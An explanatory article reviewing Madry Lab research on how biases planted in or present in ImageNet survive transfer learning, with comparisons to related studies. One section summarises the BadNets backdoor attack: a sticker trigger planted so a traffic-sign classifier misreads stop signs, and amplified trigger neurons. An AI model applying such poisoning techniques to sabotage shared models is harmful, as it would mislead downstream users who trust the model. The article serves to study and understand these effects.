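# Madry Lab on bias transfer and the role of pre-training data in transfer learning

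## Transfer learning and the questions the two papers ask

Transfer learning means building a machine-learning model for one task by starting from a model already trained on another. It is routine in computer vision. A team with a few thousand labelled photographs will usually adapt an existing image classifier (a program that sorts images into a fixed set of categories) rather than train one from scratch. In July 2022, Aleksander Madry's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released two papers on what the adapted classifier retains from the original model's training data. One is about unwanted dependencies that persist after the model is adapted to a new task, and the other is about which parts of the original data help or hurt the adapted model's predictions.

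*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain et al., 2022) begins with a researcher who wants to tell animals apart in photographs. The researcher has a small set of labelled pictures and has carefully removed spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in this data but need not hold elsewhere (for example, every cow stands on grass). The researcher has also checked that each relevant subgroup has enough examples. But the set is too small to train an accurate model on its own, so the researcher downloads a model that another organisation trained on a huge and perhaps proprietary collection, and continues training it on the animal pictures.

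Both papers call the huge collection the source dataset and the downloaded model the source model. The animal pictures are the target dataset, telling the animals apart is the target task, and the continued training is fine-tuning. Some source models have known faults, such as relying too heavily on texture or on where an object sits in the frame. The researcher expects a carefully composed target dataset to keep such faults out of the final classifier, and the bias paper tests whether it does.

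### Freezing the network or letting all of it change

A classifier of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer uses adjustable values, called weights, to transform the numbers it receives from the layer below. The last layer turns the resulting description of the image, called its features, into one score per category. Those categories belong to the source dataset, so adaptation starts by replacing the last layer with one that has random weights and an output for each target category.

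In fixed-feature transfer, training then adjusts only the weights of this new layer, which amounts to fitting a linear classifier to features that the source model computes. In the Madry group's version, the running statistics that some layers use to rescale their inputs also update. Full-network transfer starts from the source model's weights and lets training change all of them.

Full-network transfer needs more computation and usually gives better accuracy. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared the two methods for 16 networks on 12 target datasets. The source dataset was ImageNet, a public collection of labelled web photographs that has long been the field's default. Full-network transfer was more accurate in 179 of the 192 network-dataset pairings.

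The accuracy gained by training the whole network instead of freezing its features depends on the target dataset. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ordinary ImageNet models to a dataset of 100 aircraft types and got 38.5% accuracy with frozen features and 86.2% when they trained the whole network. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, the figures were 91.9% and 94.4%. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breed categories, which probably explains why its features need so little change for pets.

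The choice of method could affect bias too. With frozen features, the new last layer can use only the features that the earlier layers already compute. Full-network transfer also updates those earlier layers, so training could remove an unwanted dependence, though it may not.

### What researchers thought made transfer work

Before 2022, most research on this question varied the source model and left the source dataset alone. The best-known result was that models with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better. Kornblith and colleagues compared 16 networks and found that the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the target datasets was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 with full-network transfer. The fixed-feature correlation held only when all the networks were trained with the same recipe. Some common training settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage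 point but hurt fixed-feature transfer about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. On two fine-grained datasets, pre-training hardly helped. On aircraft, for example, one network reached 88.8% when trained from scratch and 89.0% when fine-tuned.

Earlier work by Madry's group and Microsoft had found an exception to the usual rule that models more accurate on ImageNet transfer better. In their 2020 paper, Salman and colleagues found that adversarially robust models mostly transfer as well as standard ones or better, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. These models are trained to keep their answer when an image's pixels are changed slightly in ways chosen to alter it. For one architecture, robust training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten categories, from 96.1% to 97.3%. The advantage was much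 larger with fixed features, where the best robust model scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and the best standard one scored 81.3%. The reason was unclear. At the end of *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a plain-language account published by Microsoft, the team acknowledged that the ingredients of successful transfer were still poorly understood, even empirically.

Fewer studies had examined the source dataset itself, and their findings were not fully consistent. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2016 that cutting the number of ImageNet images or categories reduced transfer accuracy only slightly. Studies had produced conflicting results on whether it is better to have many categories or many images per category. In 2018 Jiquan Ngiam and colleagues showed that more pre-training data does not always help, and that a hand-picked selection of source categories can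 sometimes work better than the full set.

Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues (2021), in *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains and Task Types*, ran more than 2,000 transfer experiments on tasks such as object detection and depth estimation. They found that the kind of image mattered most, and that a good source dataset includes images like those in the target, such as street scenes or underwater footage. They also found that a source much broader than the target did only slight harm. This is in slight tension with the reports that removing data helps, but both can be true if surplus data does harm, though usually only a little.

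None of these studies offered a way to take one prediction by an adapted model and work out which source data had shaped it.

### Two questions

"Bias" has a technical meaning here, broader than social prejudice. Salman and colleagues define it for the simplest case, a linear classifier that chooses between two labels. The classifier treats an image as a list of numbers $x$, multiplies each number by a weight from a list $w$, and adds the results to get a score $w^\top x$ that determines the label. A bias of the classifier is a direction $v$ in the space of possible images for which $|w^\top v|$ is large. Adding the pattern $v$ to any image shifts its score by the same amount, $w^\top v$, so when that shift is large, the pattern alone can change the label.

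Taken literally, this definition would count a dog's ears as a bias in a dog detector. In practice, the paper uses the word for features that should not decide the answer, such as a yellow square pasted onto a photograph, or a person's gender when the task is to predict age. A deep network has no single $w$ to inspect, so the experiments compare the model's behaviour with and without the feature.

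Bias transfer occurs when such a sensitivity persists after adaptation, and the first paper's question is whether this happens even when the target dataset is clean. A dataset can be clean in two ways. The feature may be missing from the target images, so fine-tuning provides no evidence about it. Or the feature may be present but no longer predict the label, for instance because it appears equally often in every category. This second kind of dataset, called de-biased, is the stricter test because fine-tuning on it provides evidence against relying on the feature.

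*A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2023) addresses the other question, which parts of the source dataset drive the adapted model's predictions. It estimates how the model's performance on a target image would change if the source dataset had lacked a given category. This change, averaged over many trained models, is called transfer influence. An experimenter must already have a suspect feature in mind to test for bias transfer, but not to calculate transfer influence, because the same calculation covers every source category and, with some changes, every source image.

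The two papers came out six days apart and share four authors. Hadi Salman, Saachi Jain, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom are equal first authors of the bias paper, with Eric Wong and Madry as co-authors. All six were then at MIT, and they posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 6 July 2022. The data paper followed on 12 July, with Jain, Salman and Alaa Khaddaj as equal first authors and Wong, Sung Min Park and Madry as co-authors. Its final version appeared in June 2023 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the main venues in the field. By then Wong had moved to the University of Pennsylvania. The same project also produced an MIT thesis, *On the Role of the Source Dataset in Transfer Learning* (Khaddaj, 2022), which has nearly the same abstract as the data paper.

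The bias paper seems never to have appeared at a conference or in a journal. The code repository that Salman and colleagues direct readers to lists only the preprint as the work to cite. The paper's themes reappear in Salman's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Towards ML Models That We Can Deploy Confidently*, which Madry supervised. The thesis abstract mentions both the biases that data can introduce through transfer learning and the framework for tracing them.

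### The shared experimental set-up

Most of the experiments in both papers use the same setup. The source dataset is ImageNet-1K, the usual version of ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. The source model is nearly always a ResNet-18, a fairly small network by the standards of 2022, trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 1,024 images. It is about 63% accurate on ImageNet, well below the 71.6% to 80.8% of the networks in the study by Kornblith and colleagues. The group gave up accuracy to train more models, which is sensible for experiments that compare many of them, but the typical model in these papers is therefore weaker than one a practitioner would choose to download.

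The pre-trained models are then adapted to eleven standard target datasets. Oxford 102 Flowers is the smallest, with 2,040 training images in 102 categories. Oxford-IIIT Pets, with 3,680 images of 37 breeds, is perhaps the closest to the animal researcher's collection. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, and Food-101 has 75,750. Where categories differ in size, the papers report accuracy for the bias experiments as an average over categories, so that large ones do not dominate.

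Ten of the eleven datasets also appear in the 2018 study. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found that all 12 datasets in that study came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. ImageNet's images also come from the web. On six datasets collected for practical purposes, including skin-cancer images and camera-trap photographs, Fang and colleagues found that higher ImageNet accuracy largely stopped predicting higher accuracy on the new task. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of 0.05 points or less on four of the six. Findings from the eleven web datasets may therefore not carry over to a hospital's scans, which look much less like the source images.

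The data loader that Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023) describe in *FFCV* made the experiments practical. A data loader is the software that reads training images and prepares them for the graphics processors (GPUs) that train the model. They timed a standard set-up on a cloud machine with eight GPUs. Reading all of ImageNet from memory took 75 seconds, but also decoding, cropping and flipping the images brought the total to 1,200 seconds. Training a model as well added very little time. The GPUs were idle most of the time, and with ideal loading the same machine could have trained up to 30 times faster.

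FFCV closes most of this gap by packing the dataset into a single file, compiling the image processing into fast machine code, and preparing upcoming images while the GPUs work on the current ones. It suits the Madry group's purposes particularly well because an index in the file makes it easy to train on any subset of the images, and a machine with eight GPUs can train eight ResNet-18s at once from one shared copy of the data with no loss of speed.

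With this loader, Salman and colleagues could train an ImageNet model in about an hour on a single V100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Training a model on half of ImageNet takes about half an hour. Jain and colleagues trained 7,540 of these models for their influence estimates, and the whole job, including fine-tuning, took less than 20 days on eight V100s. They had to pre-train the models only once, because the same source models can be reused for any new target task. A smaller run of 1,000 models takes slightly more than two and a half days and gives noisier but still meaningful estimates.

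## Planting a yellow square in ImageNet to see whether a bias survives

The most direct way to test whether a bias survives adaptation is to plant one in the source dataset. The experimenter then knows what the feature looks like, how often it occurs and which label it accompanies, and can train a second source model without it for comparison. Salman and colleagues did this in the bias paper with a yellow square. They first give a short argument about linear classifiers for expecting a planted bias to survive.

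### The linear argument

Suppose a linear classifier has learned its weights $w$ from the source dataset, and fine-tuning continues from those weights on a small target dataset. The method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes target images one or a few at a time and nudges the weights to reduce the error on them. Code the two labels as 0 and 1, and let the error on an image $x$ with label $y$ be half the squared difference between the score and the label. One step is then

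$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(w^\top x - y)\,x,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number, the step size. The quantity in brackets is a single number, so each step adds some multiple of the image $x$ to the weights. However long training lasts, the total change is a combination of target images. The set of all such combinations is the span of the data. In any direction at right angles to the span, the weights stay exactly as pre-training left them.

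An "image" of two numbers is enough to see this. The first number represents the real content, and the second represents the trigger, the pattern planted to create the bias. Suppose the source weights are (1, 3) and the target dataset holds one point, (2, 0), with label 1. Its score is 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, which is 1 too high. With a step size of 0.1, the first training step changes the weights to (0.8, 3) and the second to (0.68, 3). Training settles at (0.5, 3), where the score is exactly 1. The second weight stays at 3 because the second coordinate of the only target point is 0. The adapted classifier fits its data perfectly, but adding the trigger to any input still raises the score by 3, which is three times the gap between the two labels.

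If we add a second target point, (2, 1), also with label 1, fitting both points requires $2w_1 = 1$ and $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The only solution is (0.5, 0), so one example that contains the trigger is enough to change the trigger's weight from 3 to 0.

A colour image at the usual ImageNet input size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, far more than two. The largest of the eleven target datasets has only 75,750 training images, so a linear classifier on raw pixels would have directions that fine-tuning does not change for any of these datasets. A yellow square may lie only partly in those directions, because ordinary photographs also have yellow things in their corners. Fine-tuning can change the part of the square's effect that overlaps with the target images, and it preserves the rest.

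Salman and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as minimising squared loss but print the gradient of the logistic loss, $(\sigma(w^\top x) - y)\,x$, where $\sigma$ maps the score to a value between 0 and 1. The main conclusion still holds, because the logistic gradient is also a number times $x$, but the second half of the example above would change. For an example with label 1, logistic loss always falls as the score rises, so the point (2, 1) would push the trigger's weight slightly above 3. Only examples that combine the trigger with label 0 would push it down.

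Actual training differs from the argument in two further ways that the paper does not discuss. The first is weight decay, which is routinely used to shrink every weight a little at each step, including weights that the data don't affect. Its effect is probably small. At 0.0005, the rate the group used when pre-training on ImageNet, and with an illustrative step size of 0.01, a thousand plain gradient steps would shrink such a weight from 3 to about 2.985.

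The new last layer is a bigger departure from the linear case, where fine-tuning starts from the source classifier's own weights. In practice, adaptation replaces the layer that tied the trigger to a source label. The earlier layers' response to the trigger can survive, and the new layer may turn it into a bias towards some target category. With the earlier layers frozen, the new layer is itself a linear classifier, but its inputs are the 512 features that a ResNet-18 computes, and even the smallest target dataset has 2,040 training images. Those images could span every direction in the feature space, in which case training could change the new layer's weights in any direction. The linear argument is therefore a good reason to run the experiment, but it does not establish what a deep network will do.

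### An earlier test on traffic signs

Five years earlier, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) at New York University had shown in *BadNets* that a planted trigger can survive transfer. They were interested in sabotage, where someone uploads a model with a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when an image contains a chosen pattern. In their best-known demonstration, they added a sticker to training images of American stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The resulting network read more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they put a yellow Post-it note on it.

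For the transfer test, they took a backdoored network trained on the American signs, kept its convolutional layers (the early layers, which extract visual features) and retrained the three final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The adapted network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. For a network adapted from an American model without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points when the source model was backdoored and by 2.5 when it wasn't.

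Salman and colleagues call this adapted model "still highly sensitive" to the trigger, which slightly overstates a net effect of about 11 points. The larger drop of 25% that Gu and colleagues quote in their abstract comes from a strengthened attack. They found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied those neurons' input weights by 20 before releasing the model for adaptation. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered images, but also to 68.3% on clean ones. The same neurons responded to the trigger in the Swedish network, as expected, because retraining had not changed the convolutional layers. This fits the idea that a bias survives in the features.

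### The square, the dogs and the attack success rate

The Madry group adapted the backdoor attack for their experiment. An attacker usually adds the trigger to random images and relabels them all as one category. Salman and colleagues instead added the yellow square to a share of ImageNet's dog photographs, which fill 118 of the 1,000 categories, and kept the correct labels, so the square became a reliable sign of a dog. They hoped to add this one spurious correlation without disturbing the others in the dataset. If 10% of the dogs carry the square, roughly 15,000 images are altered, or a little over 1% of ImageNet.

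They then adapted the resulting source models to the target datasets. Except in the de-biasing test, the target training images contained no squares, and the square appeared only at test time.

To measure its effect they use the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong once the trigger is added:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,C(T(x)) \neq y \mid C(x) = y\,\right].$$

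Here $C$ is the classifier, $T$ is the operation that adds the square, and $y$ is the correct label of image $x$. In a hypothetical test of 200 images, the adapted model classifies 160 correctly. Adding the square to those 160 makes the model misclassify 40 of them, so the ASR is 40/160, or 25%. The 40 images it misclassified without the square do not count.

An ASR of 25% would not demonstrate bias transfer on its own. A square covers part of the picture and looks out of place, and either could cause mistakes in a model that never saw one in training. The experiment therefore needs a second source model, trained on clean ImageNet and adapted in the same way. If that model classifies 150 of the 200 images correctly and the square makes it misclassify 15 of those, its ASR is 10%, and only the difference of 15 percentage points is attributable to the planted correlation. In the traffic-sign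 study, for example, the average accuracy of a network trained on clean data fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when a yellow square was added to American signs.

The ASR also does not record which wrong category the model predicts, so it does not distinguish a square that pushes every image towards one category from a square that scatters them across many. For most of these target datasets, the square could not push images towards "dog" anyway, because a collection of aircraft or flowers has no such category.

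### Results when the target images have no square

With frozen features, the planted bias transferred consistently across the target datasets: models adapted from the source with squares had a higher ASR than models adapted from clean ImageNet. Salman and colleagues plot the rates as bars but do not state them in the text. The error bars show one standard deviation over five random trials.

The bias also transferred when they fine-tuned the whole network, but less strongly. This fits the idea that the earlier layers carry it. Training on target images without the square doesn't specifically discourage the network from responding to it, so any weakening is presumably a side effect of other changes to the network.

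The full-network result may depend on the choice of network. In an appendix, Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with several other standard architectures, training a clean and a planted version of each on ImageNet and adapting both to CIFAR-10. The bias transferred in all of them when the features were frozen. With full-network transfer, every other architecture seemed more robust to the trigger than ResNet-18, the network used for all the trigger results in the main text. The main text's claim that biases still transfer under full-network fine-tuning therefore rests on the architecture that seemed most susceptible of those they tried.

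The appendix does not show that other networks are immune. Salman and colleagues' caption describes the bias as transferring "to a lesser degree", and they compared the networks on only one target dataset, CIFAR-10. That dataset is much larger than most of the other targets, which may give fine-tuning more opportunity to overwrite what the source model learned. It is an open question how the other architectures would behave on a small dataset, such as the flower photographs. Still, someone who fine-tunes every layer of a different network on a large, clean dataset has less reason to worry about a planted trigger than the main text suggests.

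### How often the square appears in the source data

Salman and colleagues varied the share of ImageNet dog images that carried the square. In the source model, a larger share led to a higher ASR on ImageNet images. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the bias transferred even when only a small share of the source images carried the square, and a larger share did not clearly increase it.

One possible explanation is that the share of squares mostly affects how heavily the source model relies on the square in its last layer, which adaptation discards. A modest number of examples might be enough for the earlier layers to develop a response to the square, which the new last layer can then use. The paper does not test this. If the result held for other target datasets, measuring a source model's biases on the source task would not be enough to vet it, because a low reading there would not guarantee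 a low one after transfer.

Salman and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that the strength of the correlation between trigger and label does not affect the final model's sensitivity. The experiment does not quite support this. The square appears only on dogs, so an image with a square is always a dog, and only the share of dogs with squares varies. A test of a less reliable cue would put the square on, say, 60 dogs for every 40 cats. Natural biases are usually less reliable in this way, since a grassy background makes a cow more likely but does not guarantee one.

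Salman and colleagues write in the introduction that planting "just a few images" can cause bias transfer, but even 1% of ImageNet's dogs is about 1,500 photographs. That is still a small share of the whole dataset, about one image in a thousand.

### Adding the square to the target data

A researcher who knows about the square can do more than keep it out of the target dataset. To de-bias the target data, Salman and colleagues added the square to training images uniformly at random across categories. This corrected the bias with full-network transfer but did not fully remove it with frozen features.

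The two-number example helps explain the difference, though using it here extends the paper's argument. Suppose a de-biased target dataset has four points, with (1, 0) and (1, 1) labeled 1, and (−1, 0) and (−1, 1) labeled 0. The trigger, in the second coordinate, is equally common under both labels. If both weights can change, training with either logistic or squared loss will reduce the trigger's weight towards 0, and the classifier will label all four points correctly.

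If the source weights (1, 3) are frozen, a new last layer receives only the combined score. The two points with label 1 have scores of 1 and 4, and the two with label 0 have scores of −1 and 2. No cut-off separates 1 and 4 from −1 and 2. The new layer cannot remove the trigger's effect because the frozen layer has already mixed the trigger with the content. Unfreezing the weights solves the problem, since training can then reduce the trigger's weight of 3.

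A ResNet-18 passes 512 features to its last layer rather than one, which makes it much easier for that layer to separate the square from the content. If the square always shifted the features by the same amount in the same direction, the last layer could cancel the shift with little loss of accuracy. De-biasing helped only partly, which suggests that the shift varies from image to image, that it overlaps with features the target task needs, or that training stopped before the layer had finished adjusting. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

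Even where de-biasing worked, it required knowing exactly what to add. Researchers can easily paste a yellow square onto half the images in every category, but they can't as easily add a feature such as a person's apparent gender, so they have to balance it by choosing which photographs go into the target dataset.

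## Biases from real photographs, and whether better fine-tuning data removes them

A yellow square is easy to control, but it is unlike the biases people usually worry about, such as reliance on background or a person's gender. Salman and colleagues therefore ran three more tests on real images. In two, they selected photographs so that the source dataset contained a strong spurious correlation. In the third, they looked for biases already present in unmodified ImageNet.

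### Dogs with people, and old men

MS-COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with labeled objects. Salman and colleagues used it to build a source dataset of cats and dogs in which the dogs tended to appear with people, and a comparison source dataset with no people. They trained a ResNet-18 on each, then fine-tuned both models on 485 new images of cats and 485 of dogs, none with people.

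The biased source model was more likely to predict "dog" when a person was in the picture, and the adapted model was still highly sensitive to people, whether or not its features were frozen. The linear argument predicts this, since target images without people provide no evidence about how a person's presence relates to the label.

The expected size of the effect is harder to judge because the paper describes the source data inconsistently. In the main text, dogs always appear with people, but the appendix lists 4,000 dogs with people and 1,000 without, and 1,000 cats with people and 4,000 without. The appendix's table for the next experiment, on faces, has the same four numbers, so one table may be a copying error. For the clean comparison dataset, the appendix lists 1,000 cats but only 100 dogs, which may also be a misprint. If the printed counts are right, the biased source dataset had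 10,000 images and the clean one had 1,100, so the two source models differed in much more than their exposure to people. The model trained without people was also slightly sensitive to them, which Salman and colleagues attribute to other objects in the pictures.

The experiment on faces is better controlled. It used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as gender and hair colour, and the task was to classify faces as old or young. Every dataset had 10,000 images, and the target images did not overlap with the source images.

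| Dataset | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Comparison source | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Target: only women | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Target: 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Target: 50% women | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Guessing age from gender alone would be right 80% of the time in the biased source dataset, but only 50% of the time, the same as chance, in the two target sets that include men.

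The bias persisted anyway. Across all three target sets and both transfer methods, the model adapted from the biased source was more sensitive to gender than the one adapted from the balanced source. This comparison is needed because the make-up of the target set also tilted the models towards one gender or the other. The plot in the main text is captioned as showing a target set with equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix it shows the set with 80% women. The discrepancy matters little because the appendix includes the results for all six cases.

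This is the paper's best evidence that a de-biased target dataset may not be enough. In the yellow square experiment, full-network transfer on de-biased data did correct the bias, and Salman and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the source and target tasks were the same, so features that mixed age with gender were immediately useful for the new task. Another is that training was short, and longer training might have removed more of the bias. The only settings listed for CelebA are batches of 1,024 images and 20 epochs, or about 200 weight updates for 10,000 images.

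### Pasting ImageNet's own patterns onto other images

In both of those tests, the experimenters strengthened the correlation themselves. For the third test, Salman and colleagues looked for features that an ordinary ImageNet model already associates with a category and that are easy to overlay on an image. They chose a yellow circle (tennis ball), a chain-link pattern (chain-link fence) and a hat (cowboy hat). Pasting each feature onto ImageNet images shifted the model's predictions towards the matching category, which confirmed that the source model had the bias.

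They then pasted the features onto test images from target datasets that have no such categories. On CIFAR-10, models adapted from ImageNet then heavily favoured particular categories, whether their features were frozen or the full network was fine-tuned. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions almost evenly. The chain-link pattern had similar effects on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes, as did the yellow circle on datasets of aircraft, birds and scenes and on CIFAR-100, a 100-category version of CIFAR.

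These results show that pre-trained models respond to the patterns in a way that models trained from scratch do not. They are weaker evidence that the response comes from the tennis balls and fences in ImageNet. In the yellow-square experiment, the two source models differed only in the planted squares. Here, one model was pre-trained on ImageNet and the other was not pre-trained at all, so the comparison includes every effect of pre-training.

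Pre-training can change a model's biases even when the source data has no matching bias to pass on. Salmani and Lewis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, adapted an ImageNet model to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Its accuracy varied more by sex and age group than that of the same network trained from scratch, although nobody had planted a bias in the source. A more precise version of the lab's test would be to pre-train a second model on ImageNet without the tennis-ball category. The data paper later removes categories in this way for other reasons. A control that needs less computation would be to paste on an equally conspicuous pattern that matches no ImageNet category.

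The measure also can't distinguish a perfect classifier from one that guesses at random, because CIFAR-10's categories are equally common and both classifiers spread their predictions evenly. An even spread therefore doesn't prove that the pattern left a model unharmed. Pasting a pattern onto images can show that a model is sensitive to it, but not how often that sensitivity causes mistakes in practice. Chain-link fences sometimes appear in photographs of planes, for example, but tennis balls rarely do.

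### Correcting the bias with fine-tuning data

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) agreed that fine-tuned models can inherit bias, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data would correct it.

They started with a source model trained on CelebA to tell men from women, which should make it about as gender-biased as possible. Three control models were trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces instead. They fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes, and measured bias as the gap in false positive rates between women and men. For eyebags, a false positive is a face without eyebags that the model labels as having them.

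The gender-trained model was more biased than the most biased control on earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags. Gender training made no difference on the other seven attributes. Bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute was strongly correlated with one gender in the fine-tuning data, and when it was harder to see than gender. Transfer also depended on the number of fine-tuning images. The gap between the gender-trained and control models closed at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags.

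To correct the bias, they varied the correlation level, which is the share of women among images with the attribute. In one version of the eyebags task, this share was 20%. A model adapted from MoCo, a widely used source model trained without labels, had a false positive gap of −0.46, meaning that its false positive rate was 46 percentage points higher for men. Raising the share of women to 30%, only in the fine-tuning data, reduced the gap to −0.27. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random face with eyebags above a random face without them, stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap shrank to −0.05 and the AUC fell to 0.85.

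Collecting extra photographs is not always possible, so the researchers also tried giving more weight to existing ones, which helped less. An effective share of 30% narrowed the gap from −0.45 to −0.34, and 40% narrowed it to −0.17.

The eyebags figures come from the MoCo model, not the gender-trained one, and the fine-tuning data was initially skewed towards men. Much of the original gap may have come from that skew. The experiment shows that less skewed fine-tuning data produces a less biased model, but it doesn't isolate the bias that came from pre-training.

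Their second kind of bias, underrepresentation, allows a cleaner test. The source model had learned only one form of a category, such as blond hair for "light hair", and did worse on the other form, such as brown. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on 128 images and raised the other form from 10% to 30% of the positive examples. In 6 of 12 pairs, this was enough to match a model that had learned that form in pre-training. With 1,024 images, it was enough in 8 of 12.

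### Why the two groups disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the lab found biases persisting on clean target data because it froze the early layers. This explanation fits the yellow-square results but not the face results, where the lab's appendix reports that the bias persisted under full-network transfer too, even with a balanced target set. Freezing layers also doesn't rule out a correction. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, who reduced a model's reliance on spurious features by retraining only the last layer, using about 130,000 CelebA images.

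The lab used 10,000 fine-tuning images, more than twice the number at which the eyebags gap closed, so a shortage of images can't explain the disagreement. The two experiments differ in several other ways.

| | Salman and colleagues | Wang and Russakovsky |
|---|---|---|
| Source task | Old or young, with age tied to gender | Man or woman |
| Target task | Old or young | 11 other attributes |
| Fine-tuning images | 10,000 | 1,024 in the main test |
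| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
| Training settings | One listed set | Best of 20 combinations |
| Measure of bias | Difference in accuracy between men and women | Difference in false positive rates |

The choice of tasks seems the most likely cause. The lab's source model learned the link between gender and age that would later cause trouble. The Princeton model learned to recognise gender, but its pre-training did not require it to connect gender with eyebags, so any such connection had to form during fine-tuning, where the data could prevent it. The search over training settings may also have helped, since a poorly chosen learning rate can leave a network little changed by fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have repeated the lab's test on faces with tuned settings and longer training, which would settle the question.

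The two papers also have different standards of success. For the lab, any remaining difference from the balanced source counts as bias transfer. Wang and Russakovsky look for a version of the fine-tuning data that makes the gap much smaller without losing much performance. A bias that shrinks by 80% would count as persistent by the lab's standard but largely corrected by theirs. The lab plots its results for faces but doesn't give the numbers in the text.

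A later paper from Madry's own group helps to sort out what fine-tuning data can be expected to do. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, asked when pre-training makes a model more reliable on data unlike its fine-tuning data. Their rule of thumb is that pre-training can help a model extrapolate to new kinds of input but does not fix biases in the fine-tuning data. For a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, they prove that fine-tuning from initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ ends at

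$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp_{\text{ref}}}\, w_{\text{init}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the subspace spanned by the fine-tuning inputs. The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the component of the initial weights orthogonal to that subspace. The proof assumes that the inputs do not span the whole space and that the loss has a minimum.

This reuses the bias paper's linear argument for a different purpose. The argument explains why bias persists after fine-tuning on cat and dog images without people, but not why it persists after fine-tuning on balanced faces. Those faces vary in both age and gender, so a linear model trained to convergence should lose its source bias along those directions. The bias that the lab observed must therefore persist because of something the linear account leaves out, such as stopping training early or a deep network's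 ability to fit the same images in many different ways.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also report the most striking result in favour of careful fine-tuning data: a pre-trained model fine-tuned on just 64 de-biased examples of hair colour was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA. But the bias in that experiment came from CelebA, the fine-tuning data. The small set worked by not adding that bias, which is easier than removing one the source model already has.

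Adding more fine-tuning data doesn't help when that data rewards a shortcut. In one of Wang and Russakovsky's tests on COCO, with images chosen so that the objects strongly predicted gender, increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the gap between the gender-trained and control models. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that relied on text annotations in the corners of the scans, which correlate with how common a disease is at a given hospital. Of 123 images on which it did so, 121 were still affected after full fine-tuning, because the training data did not penalize this shortcut.

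### What correlations across models can and cannot show

Other researchers measure the bias of existing source models before and after adapting them, then check whether the two measurements are correlated across models. This tests whether a source model's bias score predicts its score after adaptation, whereas the lab plants a bias in the source model to test whether changing that model's bias changes the adapted model.

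Bias can transfer fully even when the biases of source models and their fine-tuned versions are barely correlated. Suppose ten source models all favour men by about 10 points and pass on all of that bias. The correlation may be close to zero because the source models hardly differ from one another. A correlation may also appear without any transfer if the source and target data reflect the same stereotypes.

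In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested ten versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They connected each one to a language model and trained only a small network between them to answer questions about images and write captions. Of 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the combined model, the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), so none was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

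With ten models, this is weak evidence against transfer. In a sample that small, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the threshold, and a true correlation of 0.5 would produce one that high only about three times in ten. Ramos and colleagues' explanation for the lack of a pattern is that training pulls the different models' representations together to suit the same language model. The average similarity between models did rise, from 0.940 to 0.994. That may be why their biases became hard to tell apart, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all ten had from the start.

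Steed, Panda and colleagues went beyond measuring correlations in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) by altering RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, before fine-tuning it to identify occupations from online biographies and to flag toxic comments. Adding noise to the model, removing bias from its word representations, or skipping pre-training altogether made little difference to most of the bias in the final classifier. After the bias removal, for example, the classifier was still 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" than one whose biography used "she". Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the classifier's bias.

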